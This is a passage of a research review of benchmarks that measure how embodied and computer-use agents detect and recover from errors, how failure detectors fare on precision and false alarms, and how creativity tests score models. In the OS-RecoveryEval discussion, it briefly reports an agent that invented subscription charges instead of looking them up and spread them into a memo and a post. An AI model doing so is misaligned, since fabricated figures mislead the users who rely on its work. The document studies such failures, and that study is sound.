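An agent very likely gets credit for a recovery only when it completes the whole task. On tabletops, an action failed in 840 episodes, so a recovery rate of 26.4% means about 222 recoveries. The success rates imply that agents also completed the whole task in about 222 episodes of this type. The numbers of recoveries and completed tasks match to within one episode in eight of the twelve combinations of intervention and setting. In the other four, there were fewer recoveries than completed tasks, which makes sense if some agents completed the task without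 the intervention occurring.

If so, the recovery rate doesn't isolate recovery, but it is still informative about strong models. When an object moves to the wrong container, an agent can't complete the task without correcting this. GPT-5.5 completed 78.6% of the disturbed tabletop tasks, so it must have recovered in at least that share of them, except where a failed action turned out not to matter. This lower limit means little for a weak model such as InternVL3.5-8B, which might notice that a drawer has closed, open it again and then fail for a different reason.

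Comparing intervention types by their recovery rates is also risky. The intervention that expands the goal happens only after an agent has placed an object correctly or filled a container. Weak models often don't get that far, so the average recovery rate for this intervention comes from better runs. That alone could explain why it has the highest recovery rate even though it lowers success more than most other interventions do. The change in success relative to the undisturbed version is a fairer comparison.

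The delay has a similar problem. Agents that recovered from a failed action took about 36 steps. Wang and Li take this as evidence that agents must repair the consequences of the failure as well as detect it, but a failed action leaves the scene unchanged, and often the agent only needs to try again. If the benchmark registers a recovery at the end of the task, the delay is roughly the number of steps left after the error. Failed actions would then have the longest delays because they tend to occur early, when the agent first uses a skill.

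Two other measures come closer to error recognition. At every step, the agent must report whether its last action failed and, if so, which action and objects were involved. Detection F1 measures how well the agent identifies when a recovery is needed, combining precision and recall as in the tests of MCU's judge. Grounding accuracy is the share of cases in which it names the right action and object. Models generally do better at detection than at choosing an accurate recovery. Both tasks are easier than they would be in MCU, because the agent's history labels each recent action as a success or a failure, and having to report failures prompts the agent to check for them.

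On two tabletop tasks, Wang and Li also gave eight of the models images from three cameras instead of the list. Success was substantially lower, probably because the models now had to identify the objects and their positions themselves. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a system builds a symbolic description of a simulated home and then plans from it. On the ALFWorld household tasks, it failed to build a usable description in 4.5% of cases, but built a usable one and still missed the goal in only 1.0%. GPT-5.5's 78.6% therefore measures planning from accurate information more than noticing errors by sight.

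### Errors with and without a message

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents respond to signalled errors with what they do unprompted. Fourteen agents played for seven hours in the same world of an online survival game, where characters gather food, make equipment, build houses and fight. Each agent combined a different language model with Claude Code, software that lets a model write and run programs, so an agent could issue commands one by one or automate them.

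Lin and colleagues do better than MCU at handling cases where an agent had no opportunity to recover. For each type of recovery, they give an agent a tick if it recovered, a cross if it had the opportunity but didn't, and a dash if the problem never arose. For example, an agent that never ran out of food gets a dash under recovery from starvation.

The agents almost always recovered. Every agent that began to starve found food, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one. All but one recovered after running out of materials or losing a fight. But Lin and colleagues did not require the recovery to be quick. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 building attempts rejected because the site was invalid, and only seven accepted. An agent that has seven hours and gets a message after every mistake can recover by trying things until one works.

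The agents did worse when no message prompted them to act. Five of them built a complete house from all 37 parts, but only three added a lock to the door, which takes two pieces of wood and one of stone. The instructions for the lock were on the same page as those for the house. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stopped when the parts counter reached 37 of 37. Twelve of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots.

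Lin and colleagues see these as lapses over a long task, which is plausible for the lock. But they are not quite silent errors, because a house can be finished without being locked, and an agent may have decided that other tasks mattered more. Each agent also played only once. The contrast is suggestive, but it compares recovering from a failure with doing something optional.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using language model agents that operate software tools and have no body. The experimenters injected four kinds of fault. Three produced an error message, and agents detected these at rates within one percentage point of each other, even though each required a different response. The fourth corrupted data without an error message. Agents detected it 32 percentage points less often and missed it in 41% of trials. The study traces the weakness to detecting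 faults rather than responding to them.

The effects of a silent error can also grow before anyone notices it. In an example from *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent tried to change to another folder at step 2. The command failed without any output, so the agent treated it as successful and began building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23. An embodied agent can go wrong in the same way if it fails to put an object in a drawer but continues as if it had succeeded.

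Even when evidence of an error is available, agents often don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of language model agents and found 68 in which something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. The sample excludes runs that an agent saved by noticing the evidence, so seven out of 68 is not a general success rate.

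RoboGraphBench shows that silent errors aren't always harder to recover from. Moving a stored object to the wrong container produced no message, but it hardly affected success. If the container is open, the object's new position is in the next list the agent reads. Success fell sharply only when the object went out of sight. Recovery for these agents seems to depend mainly on whether they are shown the evidence or have to look for it.

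### A chain of hospital chores

*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra on a simulated mobile robot in a hospital. Each chore has five subtasks that depend on one another. For instance, if the robot parks a trolley slightly off its mark, the items it later picks up from that trolley will also be slightly out of place. The models receive camera images and call skills such as "pick", "push pole" and "open drawer". A run ends at the first failed subtask.

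Low scores on such a test would mean little if the chores were impossible. Jena and colleagues therefore wrote a program, the scripted robot, to complete a chore using only the calls available to the models. If it succeeds, the skills and simulated physics are good enough for that chore. They have done this for three of the ten chores so far, and ran the models only on those three. The check is limited because the people who wrote the program knew what to do. On one chore involving admission paperwork, the program also had route information that the models did not get.

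The first results cover 15 of 60 planned runs. The models made 976 calls, of which 189 failed. After 168 of the failed calls, the model tried something different, and in 111 cases the next call worked. Yet only 2 of the 15 runs completed all five subtasks.

Jena and colleagues count a call as different if the model changes the skill or any of its settings, even if it only aims a few centimetres to the left, so a different call isn't necessarily a sensible one. Calls after a failure worked 59% of the time, compared with 81% of all calls, so models were often still in trouble. Only 50 of the 189 failed calls were followed by both a working call and a completed subtask. Error messages evidently don't help much if the model can't work out what to do about them. In five runs, the model used up its last calls while getting the same error message up to 38 times.

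One subtask contains a good example of a silent error. The robot has to push the pole of an infusion stand to within 10 cm of a mark. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra each made one push that reported no failure, but the pole ended up 89 cm and 52 cm from the mark, respectively. Each model spent nearly all of its remaining calls, about 100, looking around and never pushed again. Perhaps they couldn't find the pole, or couldn't tell from the images how far away it was. By contrast, all 17 of Claude Opus 5.5's pushes on the same subtask failed with an error, and the pole was still 64 cm from the mark at the end.

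The 2 out of 15 shouldn't be taken as a measure of how often these models recover. A model can repair a mistake only within a subtask, because the first failed subtask ends the run. Jena and colleagues also aim to make each chore hard enough that Claude Opus 5.5 typically passes only one or two of the five subtasks. The runs so far were not part of that tuning, but the team had already used Opus 5.5 to choose which version of one chore to use. Each combination of model, chore and starting scene was run only once, so a repeat could easily turn out differently.

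### Which agents score low

MCU's low error recognition scores come from small game policies, and these tests show that some embodied agents do better. GPT-5.5 completed about four out of five tasks in which something had gone wrong, and nearly every agent in *ASIWorld* recovered from the errors it was told about. In RoboGraphBench, by contrast, none of the seven models with 7 to 38 billion parameters recovered from more than 12% of interventions. The three models made for robots did worst, recovering from between 0% and 0.5%.

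A 2-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on recoveries corrected 65% of the errors in ERR-Bench, more than Qwen3.8-Max, so model size does not fully explain how well models recover. The smaller model did finish fewer tasks cleanly after its corrections.

The large models also had advantages that MCU's agents lack. GPT-5.5 read a list of objects and called skills, whereas MCU's agents see only the screen and press keys. Large models did much less well when they had camera images, silent errors and no help with the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the existing models at correcting manipulation errors, corrected them in 39% of cases. Those conditions are the closest to the snow golem task, although GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't have to move the arm itself.

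## Testing whether an agent notices an error, apart from whether it can repair it

GPT-5.6 Sol left about six in ten manipulation errors uncorrected in Wang and colleagues' tests. It may have missed the errors, misjudged their cause, or lacked a repair that worked. To separate these explanations, a tester can show a model a video of a finished attempt, or a picture from before an action and one from after it, and ask whether the action failed and why, without having the model act. With a video, the tester can also ask when the action failed.

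Correctly identifying an error when asked doesn't prove that the model would have noticed it unprompted during its own work. But a model that can't find an error even when asked is unlikely to repair it except by luck.

### From explaining failures to detecting them

In an early test of this kind, *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used RoboFail, a set of 130 failed attempts at kitchen tasks, 100 created in a simulator and 30 with a real arm that a person steered. The REFLECT system turned each recording into text listing the objects, their states and positions, and any sounds. GPT-4 then checked the robot's subgoals one by one.

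If a subgoal was unmet, GPT-4 searched the text for an execution error, where the robot carried out a step badly, such as by dropping a pot. If the robot had met every subgoal but the task had still failed, GPT-4 looked for a planning error, where the steps were wrong. In one example, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second.

| Type of failure | Correct explanation | Correct time |
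|---|---:|---:|
| Execution, simulated | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| Planning, simulated | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Execution, real robot | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Planning, real robot | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The simulator supplied the objects' identities and states, but on the real robot other software had to recognise them. The real-robot percentages are imprecise because they come from only 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures. Removing sound reduced the number of execution failures REFLECT explained from 11 to 8, but did not change the number of planning failures it explained. Hearing something fall is evidently useful, and an agent that gets only images lacks that information.

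A correct diagnosis also made repair much more likely to succeed. In simulation, GPT-4's repair plans completed the task after 79.1% of execution failures with REFLECT's explanation and 41.9% without it. Without the explanation, GPT-4 sometimes repeated the original plan.

RoboFail contains no successful attempts, so it can't show how often a detector would report an error that isn't there. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) give a model a grid of still images, with a row for each camera and a column for each moment. The model first answers whether the current subtask succeeded, then explains why if it didn't. The researchers generated 49,000 training examples by disturbing successful simulated runs in seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, turning it to the wrong angle or changing the order of the steps.

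| Model | New tasks, same simulator | Second simulator | RoboFail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, AHA's starting point | 8.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 68.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o with five worked examples | 61.1% | 97.1% | 57.1% |
| AHA-13B | 70.2% | 100.0% | 64.3% |

The scores are the percentages of yes-or-no answers that were correct. LLaVA's are suspiciously low, since guessing would give about 50% on a test with equal numbers of successes and failures. Either most of LLaVA's answers were unusable, or nearly all the attempts were failures and it called them successes. In the second case, AHA could have scored 100% by answering "no" every time, and the main results include no false-alarm rate to rule this out. The main results also combine all seven types of failure, two of which (wrong order and wrong object) are closer to planning errors than to execution errors.

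### How a useless detector can look accurate

Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 subtasks and fails 50. One detector always outputs "success", and a second examines the images. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Always "success" | Second detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures it reports (true positives, TP) | 0 | 40 |
| Failures it misses (false negatives, FN) | 50 | 10 |
| Successes it calls failures (false positives, FP) | 0 | 95 |
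| Successes it accepts (true negatives, TN) | 950 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 89.5% |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy because failures are rare. Other measures show the difference:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{False-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures that the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that set off an alarm. The second detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but its precision is only 30%, because even a small share of 950 successes outnumbers the 40 failures it caught. Its F1 score is therefore

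$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{80}{185} = 43\%.$$

The detector that always answers "success" has an F1 and a recall of zero. Its balanced accuracy, which weights failures and successes equally, is 50%, compared with 85% for the second detector.

When most of the recordings are failures, a detector can look accurate by labelling every attempt a failure. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 9,440 failed robot attempts and 1,282 successful ones for *RoboFAC*. They sorted the failures into six types at three levels: planning the task (skipping a step or choosing the wrong object), planning the motion (wrong position or angle), and controlling it (a bad grasp or bad timing). Their questions cover whether an attempt failed, what type of failure it was, at which step it occurred and why. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the simulated recordings and report that its failure analysis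 was 34.1% more accurate than GPT-4o's.

The model's published accuracy at detecting failures on real robots was 80.6%, but 79.7% of those recordings were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. Navasardyan and colleagues tested the same model on 30 failures and 30 successes from the RoboFAC data. It identified all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, which gave it a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 93%. From those two rates, they calculated that it would score 81.1% on the original mix, close to the published figure.

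### Planning errors and execution errors

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test, scoring planning and execution errors separately. For a planning question, the model sees the starting scene, the instruction and a proposed plan, and decides whether the plan is correct. For an execution question, it sees images from before and after one subtask and decides whether the subtask succeeded. A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, because the robot has already acted only in the execution case.

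Guardian is an 8-billion-parameter model that describes images and reasons in writing before it answers. Its developers built its 36,000 training examples from successful robot runs. In simulation, they disturbed the robot's movements. For recordings of real robots, they kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the "after" image with the "before" image so that nothing seemed to have happened.

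The main tests used real robots. RoboFail now included successful subtasks. A new dataset, UR5-Fail, came from an arm controlled by a learned policy and recorded by three cameras. It had nearly equal numbers of successes and failures. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | RoboFail, execution | RoboFail, planning | UR5-Fail, execution | UR5-Fail, planning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 67% | 77% | 85% |
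| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78% | 53% | 59% | 67% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, trained on Guardian's data | 82% | 70% | 65% | 83% |
| Guardian | 86% | 70% | 77% | 89% |

Guardian beat GPT-4o by only one question on RoboFail's planning set, which has just 30 questions. On UR5-Fail, which has 140 questions of each kind, both models were better at detecting planning errors than execution errors. Reading the plan is often enough to find a planning error. In its tests, Guardian caught all plans with contradictory steps and 88% of those with steps in the wrong order, but only 63% of those that used the wrong object, where it had to identify the object in the image.

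Among execution errors, Guardian was best at catching those where the robot made no progress (96% caught) or missed its grasp (89%). It was worst at catching those where the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state (61%). In one such case, it detected that a pot had moved to the right burner but missed that the pot was above the burner instead of below it.

Over several test sets, Guardian correctly classified 76% of failed executions and 91% of successful ones. At those rates, about 89% of its alarms will be correct if half of all subtasks fail, as in most of these tests, but only about 31% will be if 5% fail. Its precision on a test with many failures is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a robot that usually succeeds.

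Guardian's written reasoning also suggests that this model, at least, misses errors mainly because it misinterprets the images. A person read 300 of its answers and looked for the first mistake in each wrong one. In 68% to 93% of the wrong answers, depending on the test set, the first mistake was an incorrect description of the images. In the rest, Guardian described the images correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

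### Detectors on unfamiliar robots

Guardian's advantage came partly from tests that resembled its training data. *FailBench*, by Navasardyan and colleagues, uses recordings from 14 sources. All the failures in it are execution failures, and three quarters of them happened naturally. Eleven of the sources include both successes and failures and come from outside Guardian's own project. Guardian's balanced accuracy on these averaged 59.6%, compared with 63.9% for InternVL3-8B, the model Pacaud and colleagues started from. Training on made-up failures had apparently taught Guardian to recognise those failures but somewhat weakened its general ability.

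Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, detected only 40% of the 30 real RoboFail failures, while Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, detected 73%. These older staged failures are still hard for newer models, though with so few recordings either percentage could easily be off by 15 points or more.

Often the evidence of an error is in the images but takes up very little of them. In one attempt to pick up grapes, the gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between its jaws, but two other cameras showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this, since Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before its wrong answers and 1,464 before its right ones. However, harder recordings may have prompted longer answers.

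Better images help a little. Gemini's average score rose from 77.3% to 79.7% when it first chose the part of the scene needed to answer the question and then judged a cropped image of that part. Cropping corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct answers wrong. On data from one simulated source, where the important objects were small, the score rose by almost 11 points.

### Detecting an error in time

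A correct answer at the end of a recording may come too late to be useful to a robot. Detection delay is the time from an error to the first correct alarm,

$$\Delta t = t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{error}}.$$

A tester should report average detection delay together with recall, because the average leaves out errors the detector misses. A detector that catches only obvious errors can therefore have a short average delay.

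In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect trouble before the task has failed. They moved or rotated a simulated arm away from its correct path, or stopped it, and collected 131,000 examples of these errors, each with a correction. They added about 56,000 examples without an error. The model receives images from three cameras at ten consecutive moments and predicts whether a failure may be developing, what type it is and how the arm should move to correct it. The error examples start at the tenth step of a deviation because the deviation is hard to see before then. To check each correction, software replayed the error, applied the correction and kept the example only if the robot then finished the task.

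Adding the FailSafe model to three VLAs raised their average success in simulation by up to 22.6%. This gain depends on both how well the model detects errors and how well it corrects them, so it doesn't measure either ability alone.

Other detectors use signals from the policy itself. SAFE learns a failure score from the internal activity of a VLA, and others check whether successive action chunks agree. Many need no examples of failure, because their developers set the alarm threshold from successful runs alone. But Navasardyan and colleagues point out that such detectors are tied to one policy, and that the ones using internal activity become less accurate when the scene has clutter, new objects or different lighting, or when the instructions are reworded.

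### What false alarms cost over a long task

The second detector in the invented example gives a false alarm after 10% of successful subtasks. Over 20 successful subtasks in a row, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 88\%,$$

if the alarms are independent. A detector that checks every second needs a far lower rate. Even at 0.1% per check, it would have a 26% chance of interrupting a five-minute task that was going perfectly well.

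Whether this matters depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Suppose again that 5% of subtasks fail. Without a detector or any way to recover, the robot finishes all 20 subtasks in $0.95^{20} = 36\%$ of runs. The second detector catches 80% of the failures. If the robot repairs half of those, it recovers $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 2\%$ of subtasks and finishes $0.97^{20} = 54\%$ of runs, as long as false alarms do no harm.

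But false alarms follow $0.95 \times 0.1 = 9.5\%$ of subtasks, so the robot also makes about two needless repairs per run. If a share $q$ of these spoils the task, the detector helps only when

$$0.095\,q < 0.02, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 21\%.$$

If 30% of needless repairs spoil the task, the robot finishes only 30% of its runs, fewer than it would finish without the detector. Looking at the scene again is almost harmless, but putting down an object that the robot was holding correctly may spoil the task.

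Pacaud and colleagues measured the combined effect in three tasks on a real robot. The robot checked its plan and each subtask, and could retry up to three times. In half of the attempts, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one.

| Detector | Normal attempts completed | Disturbed attempts completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
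| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained detector helped a lot when people caused errors but seemed to reduce success when they didn't. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector's difficulty telling success from failure. The drop was six attempts, which could be chance, although success fell on all three tasks. In simulation, the same detector raised success slightly, from 45% to 49%. Guardian raised success whether or not people caused errors, so adding a detector doesn't have to reduce success when they don't.

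*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that keeps detection entirely separate from action. A vision-language monitor compares recent images with the starting scene, decides whether to intervene and specifies a repair. A separate policy carries out the repair, and the monitor then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. On four real tasks, adding the recovery skills raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5%. Because the monitor doesn't move the arm, a tester could measure its false alarms on recordings alone.

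### Using hints to find the missing step

The hint method keeps the agent acting but gives it part of the diagnosis. For the snow golem, a tester could restart the agent several times from the moment when the blocks were in place and no creature had appeared. The tester would give no hint in the first run, then say that something had gone wrong, then that the problem was the pumpkin, and finally that the pumpkin had gone on too early (if that was the cause). An agent that recovers only after the first hint had failed to notice the error. If it needs the second hint, it had failed to locate the error, and if it needs the third, it had not understood the cause. An agent that fails even with all three hints probably lacks the skill to repair the error, provided that, unlike VPT, it can take instructions.

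The largest experiment of this kind tested computer-use agents, which are not embodied. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long office and personal tasks. In one run, the agent invented subscription charges instead of looking them up, then copied them into a memo and a draft post. Human annotators found the step where each run first went wrong and removed unrelated earlier mistakes. Their benchmark, OS-RecoveryEval, has 2,250 starting points, from 0 to 25 steps after the error. Each agent resumed its own failed runs three times from each point, once without a hint, once with a warning that an error existed, and once with the error's location and type.

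| Agents | No hint | Error exists | Location and type |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 | 18.0% | 24.3% | 36.8% |
| Three weaker agents | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The figures are the share of starting points from which the agent completed the whole task. For the three stronger agents, the warning added about 6 percentage points, and the location and type added another 12 or 13. Finding the error was therefore a bigger obstacle than suspecting that there was one. But the last hint combines where the error is with what it is, so the experiment can't separate those two. The stronger agents also failed from 63% of the starting points even with the full hint, which suggests that repair was the largest obstacle of all. (Some of these failures may have come from new mistakes later in the task.)

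How much help the agents needed depended on the kind of error. When they resumed right after the error, they recovered 48 times without help, and 33 of these recoveries were from execution errors such as a misplaced click, which are usually visible on the screen. The warning added 15 recoveries, 13 of them after the agent had misread something. Telling the agents the error's location and type added 23 more, 19 of them from planning errors, which no agent recovered from without this hint.

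Hu and colleagues also checked whether agents went back to the source of the problem when it was in a different application from the one on the screen. The agents did so in 33% of runs without a hint, 39% with the warning and 93% with the location. In all three conditions, only about one in ten of the runs that went back ended in recovery, so the location hint helped agents return to the source but didn't make them better at repairing the problem.

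Without hints, the agents explicitly said something was wrong in only 20% to 38% of runs. In runs that resumed immediately after the error and in which the agent noticed it, the average delay was 9 to 42 steps, depending on the agent. Hu and colleagues adapted this awareness measure from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which tests computer agents on 1,216 cases built from agents' own mistakes. The measure may miss an agent that corrects an error without mentioning it. It also shares RoboFail's weakness, because every starting point contains an error and an agent that always reported one would score 100%.

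Training on recoveries raised awareness somewhat. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that Hu and colleagues trained this way noticed 32% of its own errors, up from 20%, and recovered from 10%, up from almost none. Its highest awareness score was 44%, on errors another agent had made, and it recovered from 13% of those. It never recovered once 20 or more steps had passed since the error. The agents keep only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by 25 steps they no longer have the image of the original mistake. None of the six original agents recovered from that point without a hint either.

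Even when an agent or tool flags a problem, the response is often inadequate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs, a sample that leaves out runs an agent saved. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of them, but no response removed the underlying error. In these runs, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible only near the end, when other work already depended on it.

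## Measuring creative products and improvised solutions

In 2012, the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out the standard definition of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness. An agent can easily pass a test of only one of these without being creative. Suppose an agent has two kinds of block and a space three blocks wide, three deep and four high. Each of the 36 positions can hold either kind of block or air, which gives $3^{36}$, or about 150 quadrillion, arrangements. If the test checks only for originality, an agent that places blocks at random will almost certainly pass by building something nobody has built before, even though the result is almost certainly not a house. If the test checks only for a usable house, an agent that builds the same hut every time gets full marks.

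Multiplying the two conditions avoids both problems. If originality $o$ and effectiveness $e$ each run from 0 to 1, then

$$c = o \times e$$

is zero for the random pile and zero for the standard hut, whereas an average would give each of them 0.5. Few tests work this way. Some have judges look at what an agent made, and these say little about whether it works. Others take away the usual tool and check whether the agent finds a substitute, and these say little about how original the substitute is.

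### Judging what agents build

The BASALT contests ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Human judges watched pairs of recordings of Minecraft agents making things like a waterfall or a village house, and picked the better one. In the 2023 Creative Agents study, the vision-language model GPT-4V also compared buildings.

*MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind, with 1,419 creativity tasks. Each task gives the model a short instruction and a list of materials, and the prompt tells it to "let your imagination run wild". The model replies with a plan and a blueprint, which is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that each stand for a type of block. Software then places the blocks. Since the model never has to walk, aim or press a key, clumsy movement can't hide a good idea, as it can in MCU.

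GPT-4.1 looks at a picture of the finished building and grades five qualities from 1 to 10: creativity ($C$), completeness ($K$), complexity ($X$), structure ($A$) and overall look ($L$). For creativity, 1 means boring, 5 means normal and 10 means inspiring. The total is

$$S = 0.8\,C + 0.05\,(K + X + A + L).$$

A building rated 10 for creativity and 1 for completeness, intricacy and appearance would score 8.2, while one with the reverse ratings would score 2.8. The formula therefore mostly reflects GPT-4.1's rating of originality. The only firm requirement for effectiveness is that the software can carry out the blueprint; otherwise, the score is zero.

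Wei and colleagues attribute the open models' low scores largely to invalid blueprints, which score zero, rather than to a lack of creative plans. Dividing each score by the share of usable blueprints gives the average score for the buildings that software could build.

| Model | Creativity task score (of 10) | Usable blueprints | Average per usable blueprint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.24 | 100.0% | 3.2 |
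| GPT-4o | 2.73 | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.38 | 86.9% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 1.34 | 79.4% | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 60.4% | 1.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.66 | 66.5% | 1.0 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.28 | 28.2% | 1.0 |

Invalid blueprints explain only part of the gap. The buildings that the two InternVL models did produce got close to the lowest possible grade on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no invalid blueprints and the highest score of the 13 models, but its buildings were still below "normal". These models are old, so current ones may do much better.

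In a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-4o's score fell with difficulty, from 4.35 on easy tasks to 2.95 on medium ones and 0.10 on hard ones, which mostly involve large, tall structures. A usable building gets at least 1, so GPT-4o can have produced one in at most about one hard task in ten, and the 0.10 therefore hardly measures its imagination.

The prompt may also have limited the models' performance. Its only worked example is a plain box with a cobblestone floor and wooden walls, and Wei and colleagues found that agents tended to build boxes when a task called for something more elaborate.

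### How far to trust the judges

To check GPT-4.1's grading, Wei and colleagues had people grade 50 outputs from across the benchmark. The two sets of grades had a rank correlation of 0.76 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 0.86). This is encouraging for the benchmark as a whole, but the sample wasn't limited to creativity tasks, so it doesn't test the creativity grade specifically. GPT-4.1 also graded 15 creativity outputs ten times each, and most of its grades stayed within a point of their average. This consistency doesn't show that people would agree with its creativity grades.

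Human judging also has problems. Five volunteers scored the 13 models' versions of either 10 or 30 buildings, up to 390 pictures each. Most of those given 30 buildings got tired. The volunteers tended to score the versions against one they had picked as a reference, and their standards differed. This suggests that people would do better comparing pairs, as in BASALT, than giving marks out of ten. Wei and colleagues tried pairwise comparisons in a chess-style tournament, with a model as the judge. The result counts for only about 5% of the creativity score, and they usually leave it out.

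The score does not measure variety. The prompt encourages models to "maximize creativity and the dynamic range of possible builds", but GPT-4.1 judges one building at a time, so a model could put the same striking tower on every building without losing marks. Variety would be easy to measure from the blueprints by having a model follow one instruction ten times, aligning the results, and counting the positions at which each pair differs. Random blocks would score extremely high on this measure, so it would be meaningful only for buildings that pass a test of usefulness.

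### Taking the usual tool away

A tester can measure improvisation by removing the obvious tool. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) does this in text for 14,280 household problems. The model reads descriptions of the objects in a room and must identify which object would solve the problem, which part of it to use, and how.

The problems come from a knowledge base that GPT-5.2 wrote, covering eight settings, including a kitchen, a garage and a garden. GPT-5.2 divided each object into parts and listed each part's physical attributes (such as shape, material and rigidity) and current state (such as wet, hot or hard to reach). It then gave each part six uses, or affordances. One is the normal use, and the other five are "emergency" uses, rated from 1 (a last resort) to 5 (a natural substitute). Each use has conditions, such as what someone must do to the part first and what kinds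 of object it works on.

The resulting dataset has 3,816 entries, 26,238 parts and 157,427 uses. Qian and colleagues sampled only 50 objects per setting, so most of the entries must be variants of about 400 objects, such as an empty vacuum bag that can store things and a full one that can serve as a cushion. People spot-checked 0.1% of the data and accepted about 95% of that sample.

To make a problem, software draws a use from the knowledge base, and GPT-5.2 invents a situation that calls for it. Starting from the use is easier than inventing a problem and then looking for an answer, and it gives every problem at least one recorded solution. GPT-5.2 then checks that no other part of the same object would do the job better, and removes any other object that would do it better. The remaining 3, 6, 9 or 12 objects are distractors.

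### One problem from start to finish

Qian and colleagues give the example of a pair of reading glasses, whose parts are the front frame, lenses, hinges, arms and arm tips. A lens is a rigid, fragile disc of clear glass that is normally used to magnify. One emergency use is to cut or scrape small, thin, soft things, such as tape, paper and fruit skin, with the broken lens. This use is rated only 2 because it is dangerous and ruins the glasses.

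The rest of this problem is invented, but it follows their procedure. Suppose the software selects the cutting use. GPT-5.2 chooses something to cut and writes: "A parcel has arrived, taped shut, and I have no knife or scissors. What can I use?" The text must not mention glasses, lenses or sharp edges.

GPT-5.2 now compares the lens with the other parts of the glasses. If the end of an arm could get through the tape, it would be the better choice because nothing has to break, and the software would drop the cutting use and draw another. If the arms are too thick and soft, GPT-5.2 compares the lens with the other objects in the room. A house key would have to be removed from the scene because it would open the parcel more safely than broken glass. A sponge and a cushion can stay, and so can a candle if GPT-5.2 rates it clearly worse than the lens.

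Four models might answer as follows.

| Answer | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap the lens in cloth, break it and draw an edge along the tape | Yes | Yes |
| Push an arm of the glasses through the tape | Yes | No |
| Use the lens to focus sunlight and melt the tape | Yes | Yes |
| Light the candle's wick and melt the tape | No | No |

The main score is the share of answers with the right object and part, which a program checks by matching names. This check would accept the sunlight answer, even though its mechanism is wrong. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, assesses the mechanism, but only for answers that pass the name check. It compares the model's instructions with the reference solution and checks whether they meet the conditions (here, breaking the lens first), rely on the right attributes and would work. Its marks don't affect the main score.

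### What the models scored

On average, the ten models in the main test chose the right object 51.5% of the time, and both the right object and the right part 19.1% of the time. Choosing at random would get both right about 2% of the time, since a scene has 4 to 13 objects and an object has about seven parts.

The table below adds the judge's mark for how well the instructions match the reference solution. The last column combines this mark with the main score. It shows the mark as a share of full marks, with zero for every answer that has the wrong object or part.

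| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Mark for the instructions (1 to 5) | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 3.87 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 3.87 | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 2.82 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.05 | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 2.65 | 10.6% |
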